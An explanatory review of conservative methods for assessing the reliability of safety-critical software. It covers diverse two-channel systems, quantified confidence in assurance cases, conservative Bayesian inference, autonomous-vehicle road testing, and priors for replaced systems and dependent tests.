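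Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance when channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Sizewell B, with its simple secondary system, prompted the idea. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
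3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ pfd(A) × P(B is not perfect)

The two numbers can be multiplied because imperfection is a fixed property of channel B that doesn't vary between demands. For an assessor who knows A's pfd, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. Difficult demands don't invalidate the result, because the third step already assumes the worst case for them. If channel A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000.

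Nobody knows either number exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If engineers misunderstood the plant's safety requirements, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared problems and assume that the system always fails when one occurs. This gives an approximate bound of C + pfd(A) × P(B is not perfect). With C at 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to 2 in 100,000. The bound can never be lower than C, however good the channels are.

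In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) avoid using C because they think it is very hard to estimate. Their simplest rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that channel A's pfd is below 10^−5, and 95% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 10^−2. If both bounds hold, the system's pfd is below 10^−7. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 5% + 5%, however the two doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^−7.

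The same beliefs allow an average pfd as high as 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and nothing the assessor has stated rules out a system that then fails on every demand. The average pfd is the probability of failure on the next demand, so 90% confidence in 10^−7 may not be very reassuring. If the assessor is also certain that channel A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and that B's probability of imperfection is below 10%, the average is at most about 1 in 100,000.

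### Confidence across a whole argument

A full safety case may contain hundreds of claims, each supported by subclaims. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for building and judging such cases. Assessors first check that the subclaims at each step logically imply the claim above them, and look for objections that could overturn the conclusion. They then use probability as a further check.

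In their earlier work they multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, or added up the doubts. Both methods gave very low figures for any large argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead choose a formula for each step according to how its subclaims are related. For three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the options include:

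| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

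The choice of formula can clearly matter more than the exact confidence in each subclaim.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%, for a confidence of 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are independent and sufficient, and multiplying by that figure gives about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in independence and sufficiency is low. However, 89.5% seems too low, since testing alone gives 95%. If the only problem is that the methods overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for complete overlap would still give 95%.

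Where subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, they recommend a Bayesian belief network (BBN). In their example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. Requiring evidence, before testing starts, that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%. They say that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships between them matter more than the values.

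### Can anyone trust the numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. They knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used it. The methods' proponents had seldom run controlled experiments or checked past cases, and usually offered an example with a plausible answer.

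Graydon and Holloway produced implausible answers by changing such examples. One argument for a system's safety relied on engineers having identified all the hazards and eliminated each one. Cutting confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Averaging also makes the result depend on how the argument is divided. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

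Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method would give almost no confidence in safety if the hazard list were that doubtful, and that assessors would already have rejected the argument as unsound. They consider the splitting example contrived because each of ten small test campaigns would deserve less confidence than one large one. That is reasonable, but it relies on assessors reducing their figures by the right amount. The lack of experiments is a more serious objection, which more worked examples don't answer.

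Some researchers prefer to replace a single probability with a measure that separates disbelief from ignorance. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) note that the extra effort of quantifying confidence discourages practitioners, and offer a way to estimate how that effort grows with the size of the argument.

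Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced AI system cannot enable serious cyber misuse. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve the safety case. They also proposed having language models carry out an entire Delphi process, in which experts normally revise their estimates after seeing each other's. This could make estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

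Barrett and colleagues argue, in part, that developers would take a dangerous system out of service within a week. They were 48% confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day, 81% confident that staff would then update the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that staff would take the system offline within another day. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so adding them gives a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplying the confidences is correct here, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying gives about 22%, and even perfect detection would raise this only to 45%.

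## What can be claimed when an assessor can state only part of a belief?

Bayesian calculations normally start from a complete prior, which spreads an assessor's belief over every possible value of the pfd. Few assessors can supply one. An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000". Fitting a convenient curve to that statement adds assumptions that nobody has examined. CSR researchers developed methods that use only the beliefs the assessor has stated and assume the worst about everything else.

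### A bound from the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, bound a program's future failure rate using only the number of faults it contains at the start. Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and that engineers remove it the first time it does so. The fault is still present after t hours with probability e^(−rt), so its average contribution to the failure rate at that point is

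r e^(−rt)

Engineers have probably already removed a fault with a high r, and a fault with a low r does little harm. The worst case lies in between, at r = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For N faults,

expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et)

The derivation assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that someone notices every failure, and that repairs always work and add no new faults. It also needs a value for N. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, estimate N by treating each review or test as a barrier that catches some fraction of the faults. In an invented example, developers create 100 faults, reviews catch 70% of them, testing catches 80% of the rest, and static analysis catches half of what remains, leaving three. After 10,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most 3/(e × 10,000), or about one failure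 in 9,000 hours. Reaching the aviation target of 10^−9 per hour would take about 1.1 billion hours of use.

According to Bloomfield and Guerra, the bound is often within a factor of 3 to 10 of the true value, though it can be far more pessimistic. They warn that "a conservative model does not necessarily give conservative results", because N may be wrong. In one safety-critical project they studied, design and code reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults, while published figures ranged from 40% to 90%. If reviews in the example catch 30% of faults instead of 70%, it ends with seven faults.

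### One belief about the pfd

Bishop and colleagues applied worst-case reasoning to the assessor's prior. The method is now called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), and it uses the least favourable prior compatible with the few beliefs the assessor has stated. In the simplest case the assessor says only that the pfd is below y, with doubt x. The average pfd is highest if all the confidence, 1 − x, sits exactly at y and all the doubt sits at 1, where the system fails every time:

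Prob(failure on a random demand) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The assessor can put this figure into the calculation for a whole plant as if it were the true pfd, but the figure can never be smaller than the assessor's doubt. Someone with 90% confidence must use at least 0.1, however small y is. To use 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

Successful demands help a great deal. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case for an assessor whose stated bound is 0.0005:

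| Demands without failure | Figure to use, 90% prior confidence | Figure to use, 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

A single success rules out a pfd of 1. After n successes, the worst case assigns the doubt to a pfd of roughly 1/n, since a much higher pfd would probably have caused a failure by then and a much lower one would matter less. A small doubt x then adds about x/(en) to y, which has the same form as the bound for N faults.

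This answers the question left over from Sizewell B, whether fair confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 makes it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as fact. Without test results, 90% confidence is far from enough. By the same formula, about 44 failure-free test demands would make it enough, provided that they follow the operational profile and the oracle is correct.

The figure never falls below y, however many demands succeed. The assessor hasn't stated how their belief is spread below y, so the worst-case prior puts all of that belief at y. If the assessor also stated a belief about a smaller pfd, the limit would be lower, but experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

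### The chance that there are no faults

Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask experts for a probability of perfection, as in the two-channel argument, because they think experts would be more comfortable judging it. Any probability of perfection above zero removes the floor, because that probability rises towards certainty as successes accumulate. If the assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 0.0005, the probability that can be claimed after 1,000 successes is 0.000423 with a 10% initial chance of perfection, 0.000189 with 50% and 0.000032 with 90%.

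Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the probability that a system is fault-free to predict long periods without failure. A system with a 90% chance of being fault-free has at least a 90% chance of never failing. To get the same assurance for a life of 10,000 demands from a pfd alone, an assessor would have to show that the pfd is about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

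Let p be the probability that the system is fault-free, and q its pfd if it is not. After n successes, the chance of surviving another m demands is

(p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+m)) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n)

The assessor can state p, the probability that the system is perfect, but doesn't know q, the probability that it fails on each demand if it is imperfect. If q were 1, the first success would prove the system perfect, and if q were 0, it would never fail. The chance of surviving a future period without failure is therefore lowest at some value in between, and Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other prior with the same p gives a lower chance. When the future period is as long as the failure-free past one, this worst case is 83% for p = 0.5 and 97% for p = 0.9.

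A uniform prior for q gives a more optimistic prediction than the worst case, even though it seems more cautious in assuming that a faulty system fails on half of all demands on average. This is because a few successes nearly rule out such high failure rates. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 successes, the uniform prior gives a 99.95% chance of surviving another 1,000 demands, against 83% in the worst case.

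For the same reason, a prior that is cautious for one measure may not be cautious for another. The worst prior for the average pfd differs from the worst prior for long survival or for confidence in a bound, and each changes with the number of tests. An assessor who reuses one of these priors for a different measure or number of tests can get an optimistic answer without realising it.

A single failure proves that the system has faults. If the assessor has stated only p, the probability that the system has no faults, and not how likely a faulty system is to fail, the worst-case probability of future survival then drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because engineers normally stop relying on the old argument and investigate when a supposedly faultless product fails.

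### Confidence from past safe operation

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this theory explains how aircraft certification already works. The aviation guidance DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level they list. On their account, the extra work gives more confidence that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, and flight tests give some protection in case it has any.

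An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while testing before certification might provide only a thousand. Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months with a small fleet, rather than for the whole lifetime, and those months then provide evidence for the next six. Expanding the fleet slowly raises the worst-case chance of getting through the next period. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, with p = 0.9, that chance is 97% if the period doubles the total number of flights and 99.6% if it adds only a tenth.

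They proposed two tests of the theory. The first would check whether it works with realistic numbers, partly by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever suffer a related failure. Records of systems in service would provide a second estimate. In the second test, certifiers would see the completed model and say whether they found it plausible. Their agreement would show that the model describes their thinking, but only the service records could show whether their confidence is justified.

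Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed the idea of staged use in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method as tying each stage of an autonomous vehicle's deployment to a worst-case probability of safe operation over a limited future period. Early stages keep exposure low, and safe operation then supports stronger predictions. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also proposes relaxing restrictions on a system as confidence grows. In both cases, the first stage depends on beliefs formed before there is any record of use.

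### Road testing of autonomous vehicles

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that an autonomous vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how evidence gathered before road testing changes that figure. At the time, the developer Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles.

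Their assessor has confidence θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal ε, a fatality rate 100 times better than that of human drivers. The worst prior for confidence in a weaker bound p puts θ at ε and the remaining belief just above p. For 95% confidence after n miles without a fatality, this gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With p set to the human rate, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles of driving, and one with 10% needs 476 million. The requirement equals RAND's figure when prior confidence is about 50%. At 95% the formula requires no driving, since the assessor is already confident enough.

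Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Zhao, Robu and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), that how to support strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem".

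Fatalities greatly increase the mileage needed under the worst-case prior. After 43 fatalities, supporting a claim to be 20% safer than human drivers takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior. With the worst-case prior it takes 79 billion, even if the assessor began 90% confident that the fatality rate was a hundredth of the human one. That was the assessor's only favourable belief, and the deaths are evidence against it. Over 79 billion miles, 43 deaths would be about a twentieth of the human rate.

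Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. Driving in the first city can't rule out that the car is excellent there and inadequate in the second. As the clean record in the first city grows very long, that possibility becomes relatively more likely, so the number of miles needed in the second city eventually rises. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

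Developers have much more data on disengagements, when a human driver takes over. The 2019 paper fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues recommend such estimates for planning tests but warn against using them as evidence of safety. The latest software update may have broken the trend, and as the car improves, its human supervisor may become less alert.

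### Replacing a system with a better one

Suppose a plant replaces an old protection system with a new one, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved that it is optimistic to use the old system's prior for the new system and update it with the new test results, even though this seems cautious.

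In one example, the prior for the old system has an average pfd of about 0.001. If the assessor reuses it, 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system bring the average down to about 0.000009. The worst case is 0.000026, nearly three times as high. The old prior includes some very bad systems, which tests quickly rule out. In the worst case, the new system is better than those but still mediocre, so it is more likely to survive the tests.

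If the assessor is less than certain of the improvement, there is again a floor below which the worst-case figure can never fall. In a similar example, the floor is about 0.00001 if the assessor is 99% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, and about 0.0001 if the assessor is 90% sure. Some probability that the old system was perfect can remove this floor too, if that probability is greater than the assessor's doubt about the improvement.

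In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extend the approach to bug fixes, added safety monitors and deliberately stressful tests. They note that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this rule wastes relevant evidence, although a small change can occasionally make a system much less reliable.

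### Tests that are not independent

The calculations above assume that one demand doesn't affect the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

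They had their assessors allow a 5% chance that results cluster in this way. As clean tests accumulated, worst-case confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. If tests are independent, even a good system will eventually fail unless it is perfect. A long enough clean record therefore suggests that the tests are linked or too easy, or that the oracle is missing failures.

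The fall to zero depends on the prior assigning no probability to perfection, since a perfect system would explain an endless clean record. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, allowing for perfection brings the cautious and ordinary answers much closer together. An assessor can also look for the cause of a suspiciously good record, for example by checking the oracle or resetting the system between tests.

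### Are the stated beliefs any better than a full prior?

CBI still starts from someone's opinion, and Strigini and Povyakalo accept that people judge probabilities well mainly where they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts assess few products and rarely learn a product's true pfd. With CBI, they give one or two numbers instead of a whole probability distribution, so they have less to get wrong and others can challenge each number.

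Those numbers still matter a great deal, as the gap between 69 million and 476 million miles shows. A worst-case calculation protects against assumptions the assessor hasn't stated, but not against a stated belief that is too optimistic. The probability of perfection is especially hard to check, because no amount of good service proves that earlier products were perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating a product with a long clean record as having a very small pfd, which can serve almost as well as perfection in the calculation. They concede that there is little widely available general evidence about how often development methods produce such software, so the approach may at first suit organisations that keep good internal records.

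The other objection is that worst cases require too much. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that shows how much they require. The assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and gives a probability for each. The worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, and the paper's equations locate those points, even when the tests include failures.

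In one example, the aim is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. An assessor with a full uniform prior needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor who states only three interval probabilities taken from that prior needs 46,861. If one demand fails, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The extra tests replace the assumption that belief is spread evenly within each interval. As the assessor adds more, narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. Anyone who finds the worst case too harsh can therefore state more beliefs, if there is evidence for them.

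Bishop and Bloomfield relax their bound in a similar way in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. They assume that the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested, and so obtain a less pessimistic result.

Strigini and Povyakalo call pessimism "a two-edged sword" because it avoids dangerous errors but may make a prediction useless. Littlewood and colleagues agree that some of their own results may be too conservative to put in a safety case. They suggest using these results to check more optimistic models, by working out what an assessor would have to believe for the worst case to give the same figure as the optimistic model. If nobody can defend those beliefs, the optimistic figure is suspect.
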